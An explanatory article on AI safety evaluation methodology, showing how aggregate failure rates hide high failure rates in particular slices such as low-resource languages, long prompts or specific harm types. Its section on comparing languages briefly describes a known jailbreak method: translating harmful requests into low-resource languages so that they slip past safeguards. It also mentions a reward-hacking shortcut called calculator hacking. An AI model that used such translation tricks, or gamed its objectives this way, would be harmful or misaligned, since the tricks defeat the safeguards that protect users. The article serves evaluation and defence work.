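# When AI safety results hold on average but fail for some inputs: how to test, report and guarantee safety slice by slice

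## What an average safety result does and does not promise

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system breaks a stated safety rule. Evaluators assemble a set of inputs and run the system on each one. For a chatbot, the inputs are prompts, many of which ask for harmful help. A grader, either a person or a second model, then labels each response safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share of responses labelled unsafe, and developers usually publish it as one figure for the whole test set.

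*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing systems. It found that 79% use a pass/fail proportion as their main or only measure, and that only 34% state which risks they cover. A single proportion is easy to analyse and can rank two versions of a model on the same prompts, but a low average failure rate is compatible with very bad behaviour on some inputs. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Averaging is one source of that failure.

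### Inputs, slices and mixes

An input distribution describes which inputs a system receives in some setting and how often it receives each kind. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a stated property, such as language, length or subject. A slice can also combine properties, as in "long prompts in Swahili". The test mix is each slice's share of the test set, and the deployment mix is each slice's share of real use.

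The mix of prompts in a safety test can differ greatly from the mix in real use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some of this difference is deliberate, since an adversarial test should look unlike ordinary traffic, and Kaur points out that the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Either way, the test's designers chose the proportions of prompts in it.

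An invented example makes the consequences concrete. Evaluators send 2,000 prompts to an assistant and sort the results by language and length:

| Slice | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Test mix | Deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1,600 | 8 | 0.5% | 80% | 50% |
| English, long | 200 | 4 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Swahili, short | 150 | 12 | 8% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Swahili, long | 50 | 10 | 20% | 2.5% | 10% |
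| All | 2,000 | 34 | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |

The aggregate result, the failure rate for the whole test set, is 1.7%. The worst-slice failure rate, the highest among the listed slices, is 20%. Someone who pastes a long Swahili document into this assistant faces almost twelve times the published risk.

Each slice's rate is also an average, and a coarser split would have hidden the problem. All Swahili prompts fail at 11% (22 of 200) and all long prompts at 5.6% (14 of 250). The 20% failure rate appears only among prompts that are both long and in Swahili.

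### The average as a weighted sum

When the slices do not overlap and together cover every input, the overall failure rate R is the sum of the slice rates, each multiplied by its share:

R = Σ w_g × R_g

Here w_g is the share of slice g and R_g is its failure rate. With the test mix, the four terms are 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points, which sum to 1.7%. Because each failure rate is weighted by the slice's share, the aggregate gives poor warning of failures in a small slice. If the failure rate on long Swahili prompts doubled to 40%, the aggregate would rise only from 1.7% to 2.2%. A developer could lower the aggregate nearly as much by removing the last eight failures in short English prompts, where the assistant is already safest, as by eliminating every failure in long Swahili prompts.

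With the deployment mix, the same formula gives terms of 0.25, 0.2, 2.4 and 2.0 points, for an overall failure rate of 4.85%. The assistant is the same, but the rate nearly triples solely because Swahili makes up a larger share of users' prompts than of the test set.

Yu and colleagues do this calculation with real figures. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 50.0% of prompts about sexual content and 48.9% of those about violence and extremism, so the two risks look similar on the benchmark. But in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, sexual content accounts for 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism for 0.79%. Multiplying each category's failure rate (the share of prompts not refused) by its share of queries gives estimated failures of 2.97% of all queries for sexual content and 0.40% for violence and extremism, a sevenfold difference.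 Yu and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration. They are rough because WildChat's users are not a random sample of chatbot users, and benchmark prompts on a topic are probably harder than what most people type about it.

That last problem applies to reweighting in general, because swapping one set of shares for another gives the right answer only if each slice fails as often in use as it did in the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how well this holds at OpenAI. The researchers took a uniform sample of eligible ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Among disallowed-content categories whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay predicted the direction of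 the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

A realistic mix helped a good deal, but it did not make all the predicted rates reliable. For one behaviour, a shortcut that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error, they found that most of the largest misses came from differences between the replay environment and the live product, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In terms of the formula, the shares were close enough, but some of the slice rates were wrong.

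### How far a slice can sit from the average

Suppose a reader knows only the aggregate. How bad could one slice be? No term in the sum can be negative, so a single term w × R_g cannot exceed the total r. Dividing by w gives the limit: a slice with share w can fail at a rate of up to

min(1, r/w)

and it reaches that limit when every failure in the test set falls inside it. In the running example, r is 1.7%. Short English prompts, at 80% of the test, can fail at no more than 2.1%. Long Swahili prompts, at 2.5%, could fail at 68% with no effect on the aggregate, provided the other slices were clean. Any slice of 34 prompts or fewer could fail every single time.

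The share has to come from the same mix as the average, which is easy to overlook. Dividing the test average of 1.7% by the *deployment* share of long Swahili prompts, 10%, gives a ceiling of 17%, which is below the true rate of 20%.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of what an average can hide. A test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A case right and every B case wrong. Overall accuracy is 90%, but accuracy for group B is zero. The paper recommends disaggregated evaluation, in which evaluators assess and report performance separately for each group of people. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires this of clinical trials, by race, gender and age.

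The limit also has a more general form that does not need a fixed list of slices. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers the worst average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The evaluators choose which attributes may define a subpopulation (prompt length is one of the paper's suggestions). The worst case is then the average loss over the share α of inputs whose attributes predict the highest loss, a tail average known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. If the attributes are language and length and α is 10%, the worst tenth of the running example is all the Swahili prompts, with a failure rate of 11%. The aggregate alone would give a ceiling of 17% for a tenth of the test set, so the breakdown by slice has narrowed the range.

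Li and colleagues also do the reverse, fixing the highest acceptable loss and solving for the smallest subpopulation size at which the loss is certain to stay within that limit. If the acceptable failure rate is 5% and the observed rates are treated as exact, that size is about 27% of the test set here. For any smaller group, the evaluators cannot rule out a rate above 5% without looking at which prompts it contains.

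The standard practice of training a model to minimize average loss does not ensure low loss in every subpopulation either, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) note in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. A developer who both trains and tests on averages has not checked the small slices at either stage.

A marginal guarantee holds on average over all inputs drawn from one distribution, while a slice-conditional guarantee holds separately within each named slice. In its basic form, conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of plausible answers with each prediction, offers a marginal guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines this guarantee as a stated probability, over all draws, that the set contains the true answer.

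If the promise is "at most 2% of responses are unsafe" and the rates in the table are exact, it holds as a marginal guarantee on the test mix but fails on the deployment mix. As a slice-conditional guarantee, it fails on both mixes because both Swahili slices are over 2%. A slice-conditional guarantee is harder to meet, but unlike a marginal one, it protects against changes in the proportions of the named slices after release. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so if every named slice stays at or below 2%, the total does too, whatever the proportions.

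### When the safer model looks worse

Comparisons between systems add another trap. Suppose two developers each test a model on 1,000 prompts of their own choosing:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 of 500 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Swahili | 40 of 500 (8%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All prompts | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

Model A is safer than Model B in both English and Swahili, but its aggregate failure rate is much higher because half of its prompts were in the harder language, compared with a tenth of B's. On an even mix of the two languages, A would fail on 4.5% of prompts and B on 6%.

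This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid data, in which the fatality rate among confirmed cases was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group. According to the entry, a reversal is impossible if both systems face the same mix of slices, or if one system's worst slice is safer than the other's best. Full reversals appear to be uncommon. They occurred in under 3% of cases in simulations cited in the entry, though it cautions that this figure depends on whether the sampling assumptions fit real data.

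Differences in driving conditions can distort a comparison of average crash rates without reversing it. Tesla's safety reports for July 2018 to March 2021 implied that cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features such as automatic braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusts this comparison for road type. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on fast roads, which Goodall treats as freeways, but only 30% of their other miles. In a separate study of ordinary drivers, crashes per mile were about twice as frequent off the freeway. At those rates, a car driven on the Autopilot mix of roads would crash 37% less often per mile than an equally safe car driven on the other mix. Goodall's adjustment reduced the 43% advantage to 10%.

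The adjustment is itself uncertain, because the mileage split came from a study of just 28 vehicles and Goodall had to assume that the ordinary drivers' ratio also held for Autopilot. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at the robotaxi company Waymo, have since published better reference data, with separate crash benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in several US urban areas.

Evaluators can easily give two language models the same mix of prompts by running both on an identical set. But the mixes can stop matching if someone drops prompts from one model's results because they timed out or hit a provider's content filter.

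An average can hide losses on some inputs even when the mix of inputs stays the same. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The analysis showed no such side effect when all contexts were pooled, but splitting the results by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper connects this to Simpson's paradox. But if the model was given the same questions before and after training, the mixes were equal, and the simpler explanation is that flat or improved results elsewhere cancelled out the losses.

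### Three reasons a slice result can be missing

When a safety report gives no figure for a slice such as long Swahili prompts, both the reason and the right response depend on whether the test set contains many such prompts, a few, or none.

If the test includes plenty of inputs from a slice, the evaluators already have results for that slice and only need to report them separately. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% over 20 models and 10 subject areas. Individual scores range from 8.7%, in areas such as sexually explicit content and impersonation, to 100%. The paper publishes the score for each model in each area, so readers can find the low scores that the average hides.

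A breakdown by slice is unreliable when a slice has only a handful of cases. If the test set had contained five long Swahili prompts instead of 50, there would have been a 33% chance of seeing no failures, despite a true failure rate of 20%. Even 10 failures in 50 prompts leave a 95% confidence interval, the usual range of statistical uncertainty, of roughly 10% to 34%. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 prompts is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.57%, at 95% confidence. By the same method, zero in 50 is consistent with a rate of up to 5.8%. Reducing this uncertainty requires more cases from the slice in question.

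If the test mix contains no cases from a slice, more testing on that mix will not reach it. Kaur describes a system whose harmful behaviour all falls in a region that makes up almost none of the test distribution and almost all of deployment. Such a system shows no failures in testing but fails nearly every time once deployed. A test result therefore puts no limit on the deployment failure rate unless the evaluators assume some link between the two distributions.

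Gaps like this often arise for practical reasons. One Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords because commercial providers' filters would block them, so it doesn't cover a slice of obvious interest. Despite their realistic replay, Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with file attachments, and they also left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They list these exclusions and describe their estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

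An evaluator who knows the size of such a gap can still bound the overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of the running example's real users write in French, which nobody tested, and the other 95% follow the deployment mix in the table. The overall failure rate is then between 4.6%, if French prompts never fail, and 9.6%, if they always do. The 2,000 test results can't narrow that range because they include no French prompts.

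## Stating the claim and choosing the slices

An evaluator can't settle a claim about all users without testing the French prompts, but those prompts don't matter for a claim about only English and Swahili users. The evaluator should therefore write down the developer's claim before collecting any prompts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a similar first step in draft guidance on automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency, which is to define the evaluation's objectives and select benchmarks.

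Published scores often come without such a claim. HELM Safety, for example, runs a model on five benchmarks and reports one normalized mean. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HarmBench test set, says that readers commonly take that mean as a measurement of the model's safety. It argues that a score supports a claim about a model only through a warrant, meaning a reason to think the responses reflect the property in question.

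### Writing a claim that a test could refute

No test result could contradict the statement "our assistant is safe in English and Swahili", because it leaves too much open. Here is a version that could turn out to be false:

> In the 1 March release of the app, with all filters on, the assistant gives usable help with fraud, weapons or self-harm in at most 2% of its responses to adults who openly ask for it in a single message. The limit applies separately to short messages and long ones (over 2,000 words), in English and in Swahili.

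This names the system, the population of inputs, the harm and the tolerated failure rate.

The system can be a model on its own or a product with filters around it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, can test either, according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends testing each separately. If safety drops in some language, the cause may be the model, the filters or both, and the fix depends on which.

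Settings are part of the system too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.33% of harmful requests with extended reasoning off and 97.35% with it on. Anthropic also tested longer conversations without the additional safeguards that may exist in production, so those results apply to the model rather than a finished product.

The population covers who is asking, in what form and with what intent. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed use single-turn interactions, which can't support a claim about multi-turn conversations. The example claim is limited to open requests because disguised ones may succeed more often. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score responses, which threats they consider and how they sample.

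Specifying a harm is harder than it seems. Yu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to name each harm, such as toxicity or manipulation, and define it operationally. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* went further than most by writing out a policy for each of its ten subject areas. Even so, it dropped 24 of its 250 prompts because the automated grader applied the policies to them inconsistently. One was a request for the exact text of *War and Peace*, which fell under a policy against reproducing copyrighted material even though the original novel has long been out of copyright.

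The same refusal could pass one safety test and fail another, depending on how each test defines a safe response. The 20-model test counted every refusal as safe. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), which tested models on questions that children might ask, treated a bare refusal as a fault. It found that 83.8% of responses to its self-harm questions refused without giving adequate guidance.

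The tolerated failure rate can be absolute or relative. For AILuminate's top grade, MLCommons requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate its standard. The lower grades are relative to a reference system, and a system graded "Good" has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. A relative limit becomes looser if the reference system is less safe.

Evaluators should choose an absolute limit that they have the resources to check. Kaur calculates that for a limit of 1% on the harm rate, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the system below 5%. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of one in 100,000 would need about 300,000.

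The claim should also specify how evaluators will compare the result with the limit. In the running example, the assistant failed on 4 of 200 long English prompts, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5%. The slice passes if the 2% limit applies to the observed rate, but fails if it applies to the upper end of the interval. The claim also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because an assistant that refuses everything would satisfy any limit on harmful responses.

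### Reasons to list a slice

Some slices belong on the list because a known mechanism could make the system fail there. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a few widely used languages. Less common languages are therefore an obvious choice, as are prompts that mix languages or use an unusual script. A small pilot can test whether a suspected mechanism matters. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) set hateful requests in 21 kinds of story and used four styles of attack. The kind of story made almost no difference, so slicing by it would have wasted prompts, but the average share of safe responses ranged from about 7% to about 39% depending on the style of attack.

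Severe failures can justify a separate slice even if it covers few users. Arif and colleagues looked separately at prompts in which a parent or another relative may be the person harming the child. They had only 65 responses to such prompts, from 13 models, so the percentages are imprecise. In 24.6% of the responses, the model directed the child to a parent or family member without excluding the one responsible, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an outside or uninvolved adult. Advice that returns a child to an abuser is serious enough to justify reporting this slice separately and testing it with many more cases.

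The size of the affected group matters most for accidental harm, since more users means more people hurt at a given failure rate. It is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever language works, however few people speak it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends including a broader range of languages in tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

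Past failures are another source of slices. When Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found that the model was sometimes slow to refer people to crisis services in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It later changed how it graded such conversations and moved prompts about disordered eating out of the suicide and self-harm set into their own. On single messages, Mythos Preview failed on 1.80% of the disordered-eating prompts and 0.42% of the suicide and self-harm prompts. A single failure rate for the combined set, where disordered eating was the smaller part, would have hidden most of that fourfold difference.

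Evaluators who don't yet have a record of incidents can start one. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise in Singapore in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times, and the results revealed specific cultural blind spots.

### The design choices around a slice

A list of slices is only part of the design. Barocas and colleagues set out eleven choices for evaluations that report results by group. They use face recognition as their example, but the choices apply equally to language models:

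| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Show whether a gap exists or look for its cause; confirm a hypothesis or explore |
| Evaluator | Developers, who know the components, or outsiders, who may have more credibility but less access |
| Timing | Before release or during use |
| Object | The whole system or particular components |
| Setting | A laboratory or the place of use |
| Groups | One factor or several crossed; social categories such as gender or observable properties such as hairstyle |
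| Other factors | Leave them as they occur in use, hold them constant or vary them |
| Data | Reuse a dataset, scrape one, draw on the system's context of use or collect new data |
| Metrics | Which errors to count; absolute gaps or ratios |
| Analysis | Compare raw rates or account for statistical uncertainty |
| Transparency | Anything from no disclosure to publishing the data and code |

Evaluators can state a result more firmly if the evaluation was confirmatory rather than exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation starts from a written hypothesis, such as "the failure rate is above 2% in long Swahili prompts", and needs enough data on each slice. In an exploratory evaluation, evaluators can examine any slice, but their findings are leads to check in a further test. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known slice-by-slice evaluations exploratory.

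Factors other than the slice itself can produce a gap. If most of the Swahili prompts in a test concern fraud and most of the English ones concern self-harm, a difference between topics will look like a difference between languages. Barocas and colleagues describe a case from face recognition, where NIST found that systems more often failed to match two photos of the same person if that person was Asian. NIST cautioned that the cause might be that the time between the two photos differed across groups.

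Holding such a factor constant removes the confusion but can hide a problem. Poor lighting impairs face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test done only in good light would miss that gap. The most conclusive method is to vary the factor over a realistic range and give each slice the same mix. For a language model, this means the English and Swahili prompts should cover the same topics in the same proportions.

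### Crossing slices without running out of prompts

Some failures appear only when an input has two properties at once, as with the long Swahili prompts. Gender Shades (2018), which Barocas and colleagues discuss, is a well-known real example. The study tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender and found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall.

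Crossing attributes multiplies the number of slices. Ten languages, four length bands and eight harm types make 320 slices. At 50 prompts per slice, the test needs 16,000 prompts, or 32,000 if it covers both plain and disguised requests in every slice. The 2,000 prompts in the running example would provide about six for each of the 320 slices.

It helps that every prompt counts towards several slices at once. If evaluators spread 3,200 prompts evenly over the grid, they get:

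| Level of detail | Number of slices | Prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 22 | 320 to 800 |
| Two properties crossed | 152 | 40 to 100 |
| All three crossed | 320 | 10 |

A sensible plan is to report all 22 single-property slices, treat results for pairs of properties as exploratory, and add extra prompts for a few combinations of three properties where there is reason to expect failures. For adversarial tests, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining language, cultural context, and fluency or expertise. A model may behave safely in a language test but fail when the request relies on local idioms or authority structures.

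The list of languages is usually the longest. People speak more than 7,000, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of coverage. The top tier gets full evaluation, and the criteria for choosing its languages include the number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the system, the variety of language families and scripts, and the available resources. The second tier gets basic coverage. The third tier, for languages with little available data, sets a minimum level of safety and directs research towards them.

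The brief does not fix how many languages or tests belong in each tier, so here is one way to apply it to the ten languages above:

| Tier | Languages | Slices for each language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 4 lengths × 8 harm types | 96 |
| Basic | 4 | 8 harm types, lengths pooled | 32 |
| Floor | 3 | 1, with everything pooled | 3 |

This cuts the number of slices from 320 to 131. However, the result for a floor-tier language can hide poor safety on a particular harm type or length, so a report should state each language's tier next to its result.

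### How much the subject and the target matter

There is strong evidence that safety results differ by type of harm, although the sizes of the gaps are less certain. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, the models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The range across subject areas was twice as wide, from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, and no other model scored higher in that area. Command R had the worst average but still scored 90.9% on misinformation.

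Juan Manuel Contreras, who ran the test, works for the company that sells the tool he used. The tool wrote the prompts and graded the answers, though a human rater agreed with 93% of a sample of its grades. The tested models date from mid-2025 or earlier. After inconsistent prompts were removed, 226 remained, about 23 per area. Claude Haiku's 45.5% is 10 safe answers out of 22, with a confidence interval of roughly 27% to 65%. Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models, but the differences between areas were far too large to be due to chance.

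Some of the gap between areas may come from the prompts and policies. The privacy policy forbids any content falsely attributed to real people, but developers may regard such content as satire and allow it. One area's prompts can also be harder than another's. Anthropic warns against comparing risk areas in its own conversation tests because the difficulty and grading rules differ between areas.

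Brito and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the styles of attack the same and varying the targeted group. Their benchmark, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese that try to make a model produce hateful content about one of 16 groups. Each group gets about 2,000 prompts per language in which it appears, with the same four styles of attack. Across the 14 models tested, the share of safe responses differed by as much as 42 percentage points between groups within a single model. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, responded safely to 16% of the English prompts overall. The rate was 31% for prompts targeting Black people, 8% for those targeting people with physical disabilities and 7% for those targeting people with mental disabilities.

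Brito and colleagues attribute these differences solely to the models' safety training. That is a little too strong, because each prompt also builds on a hateful statement from an existing collection, and the statements differ from group to group. If the statements about disability are subtler, models will miss more of them. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the Portuguese statements came from a separate collection and models again protected Black people more than average and disabled people less, though the gaps were about half as large.

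The study also shows that a small gap between slices does not prove a model is safe. A smaller Qwen model treated all groups almost equally, but it responded safely only 2% of the time. The models are now old, the prompts are synthetic, and the study did not combine groups, so it has no separate result for Black women, for example.

Arif and colleagues asked models the same questions while varying the information about the user. Their benchmark, KIDBench, has 500 questions in ten categories, all of the kind that children aged 7 to 11 ask. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitability for the age group and emotional support. The 13 tested models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing in the prompt suggested a child. Wording that implied a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average. A one-sentence instruction that gave the user's age, without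 such wording, raised them by 1.67 points and put every model above 3.8.

A low score without any cue to the user's age is a fault if the claim covers a homework app for eight-year-olds, but not necessarily otherwise, since an adult who asks the same question may want an adult answer. The absolute scores should be treated with caution because they come from a single model grader that the researchers did not calibrate against expert scores. The improvement is more reliable, because the same grader judged all three conditions and every model improved. For a claim about children, evaluators therefore need to record whether the system knew the user's age and report results with and without that knowledge as separate slices.

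### A gap that one new category revealed

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of single harmful requests in seven languages, compared with 99.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate therefore roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%. Readers could easily miss this if they saw only the success rates, because, according to a NIST warning cited by Barocas and colleagues, people stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%.

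For this release, Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately in more than 25% of those cases, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributes the drop in the overall score almost entirely to this category. The category probably made up no more than about 7% of the test, because a difference of more than 20 points within it produced most of a 1.43-point difference overall (see the weighted sum in the previous section).

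Breaking the results down by language would not have revealed the problem, since Mythos Preview's harmless rate was between 97.5% and 98.1% in all seven languages. A harder set of prompts, which lacked the new category, did not reveal it either. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on that set and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect, because the harder set was in English only and used different prompts, but it suggests that without the new category the two models would have looked equally safe to Anthropic. Finding weaknesses in categories that nobody has listed requires other methods.

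Adding a slice also breaks comparisons with older scores, so evaluators have to run earlier models on the new prompts. Anthropic did this when it added 12 harder cases to a test of malicious coding requests. Earlier models did not consistently refuse the new ransomware tasks, and their scores fell below their previously published ones. Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests on the revised test, and Opus 4.6 refused 83.31%. Comparing Mythos Preview's new score with Opus 4.6's older, higher score would have understated the improvement.

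## Comparing safety across languages

Anthropic's nearly identical results in seven languages are surprising given earlier research. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount two well-known findings from 2023 and 2024 about low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. Translating harmful English requests into such languages raised the share that got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Even when users weren't trying to evade safeguards, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

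The idea that models are less safe in low-resource languages has since become a common rule of thumb. It fits some later models better than others, and several fail most often in English.

### Why the language of a prompt can matter

According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), safety training data is scarce outside English because hiring native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts.

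A model may also handle a language poorly, which can raise or lower its failure rate. It may fail to detect that a request is harmful and answer it, or it may produce text too garbled to help anyone. Evaluators should therefore count incoherent responses separately from refusals. Otherwise, a model could look safe in a language only because its responses are incoherent.

What a model has learned about harm in English may not carry over to other languages, even when it understands the words. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal representations of harmful prompts in low-resource languages connected only weakly to the representations involved in safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so the weak connection may not cause unsafe answers.

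Guard classifiers have the same problem with data. Some now officially support as many as 119 languages, but Sabadin and colleagues note that the classifiers' multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations of English examples.

### Testing the model and the classifier separately

When a product does worse in one language, most of the gap can come from the guard classifier that screens the model's responses. Here is one way the short prompts in the running example could have reached their failure rates of 0.5% and 8%:

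| Short prompts | Model alone fails | Classifier misses | Product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 10% of failures | 0.5% |
| Swahili | 10% | 80% of failures | 8% |

The product fails 16 times as often in Swahili as in English, with the model accounting for a factor of two and the classifier for a factor of eight. Making the model as safe in Swahili as in English would halve the product's Swahili failure rate to 4%, while bringing the classifier up to its English standard would cut it to 1%. The classifier's miss rate has to be measured on harmful responses from this particular model, since the classifier may miss them more often than the examples in a public benchmark.

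Classifiers lose accuracy outside English. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested them in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100 when it ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. On prompts, the average score was 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages, with Tamil and Burmese the weakest. Some systems lost much more than others. On general prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 94.1 to 90.6, while OpenAI's moderation service fell from 88.0 to 78.3.

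The classifiers scored about 36 points lower on requests for content that breaks a local taboo, and the drop was as large in English as in the regional languages. This suggests that the classifiers lack knowledge of the region, regardless of the prompt's language. But the choice of measure may account for part of the drop. A classifier that guesses at random gets a score equal to the percentage of items that are harmful, and that percentage was probably lower here because Tasawong and colleagues counted prompts as safe when their annotators were split.

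More capable moderation systems can widen the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using pairs of similar-looking messages, one hateful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but the systems and test sets are public.

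The study also warns against reporting only false alarms. A classifier that works poorly in a language may flag very little text in it, so its few false alarms make speakers of that language seem well treated even though it misses real abuse. The gap between English and other languages can be small, though. *IndicGuard* (2026), a classifier trained on English and ten Indic languages, scored only about 0.01 lower outside English on a scale from 0 to 1.

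A model's safety scores can reflect the provider's filter rather than the model itself. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages: English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.00 in every language because the providers' filters blocked every prompt before the model ran. The scores therefore don't show how either model behaves in any of the four languages. The benchmark also didn't measure how many harmless prompts the filters would block.

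### Comparing English with a pool that includes English

For the other 12 models, *AIR-BENCH Live* compares the English score with the score over all four languages. Because English makes up a quarter of that pool, the comparison understates the gap. If E is the English score, N the average of the other three languages and P the pooled score, then

P = ¼E + ¾N, so N = (4P − E) / 3

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 in English and 0.53 over the pool. Its score outside English is therefore (2.12 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49, and the gap is 0.16 instead of the published 0.12. The same correction applies to every model:

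| Model | English | All four languages | Implied score outside English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.04 |

The true gap is the published gap divided by the non-English share of the pool. If all languages are equally represented, the published gap is 90% of the true gap with ten languages, but only 50% with two.

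The average gap over the 12 models was small, about 0.04 after correction, and three models were slightly safer outside English. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plenty of training data, so these results don't measure safety in low-resource languages. Pooling the three languages could also hide a weakness in one of them.

### What government institutes found

The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, included low-resource languages. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, from English, French and Japanese to Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Both models are now old, and the Australian government's web page about the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, dates from February 2025.

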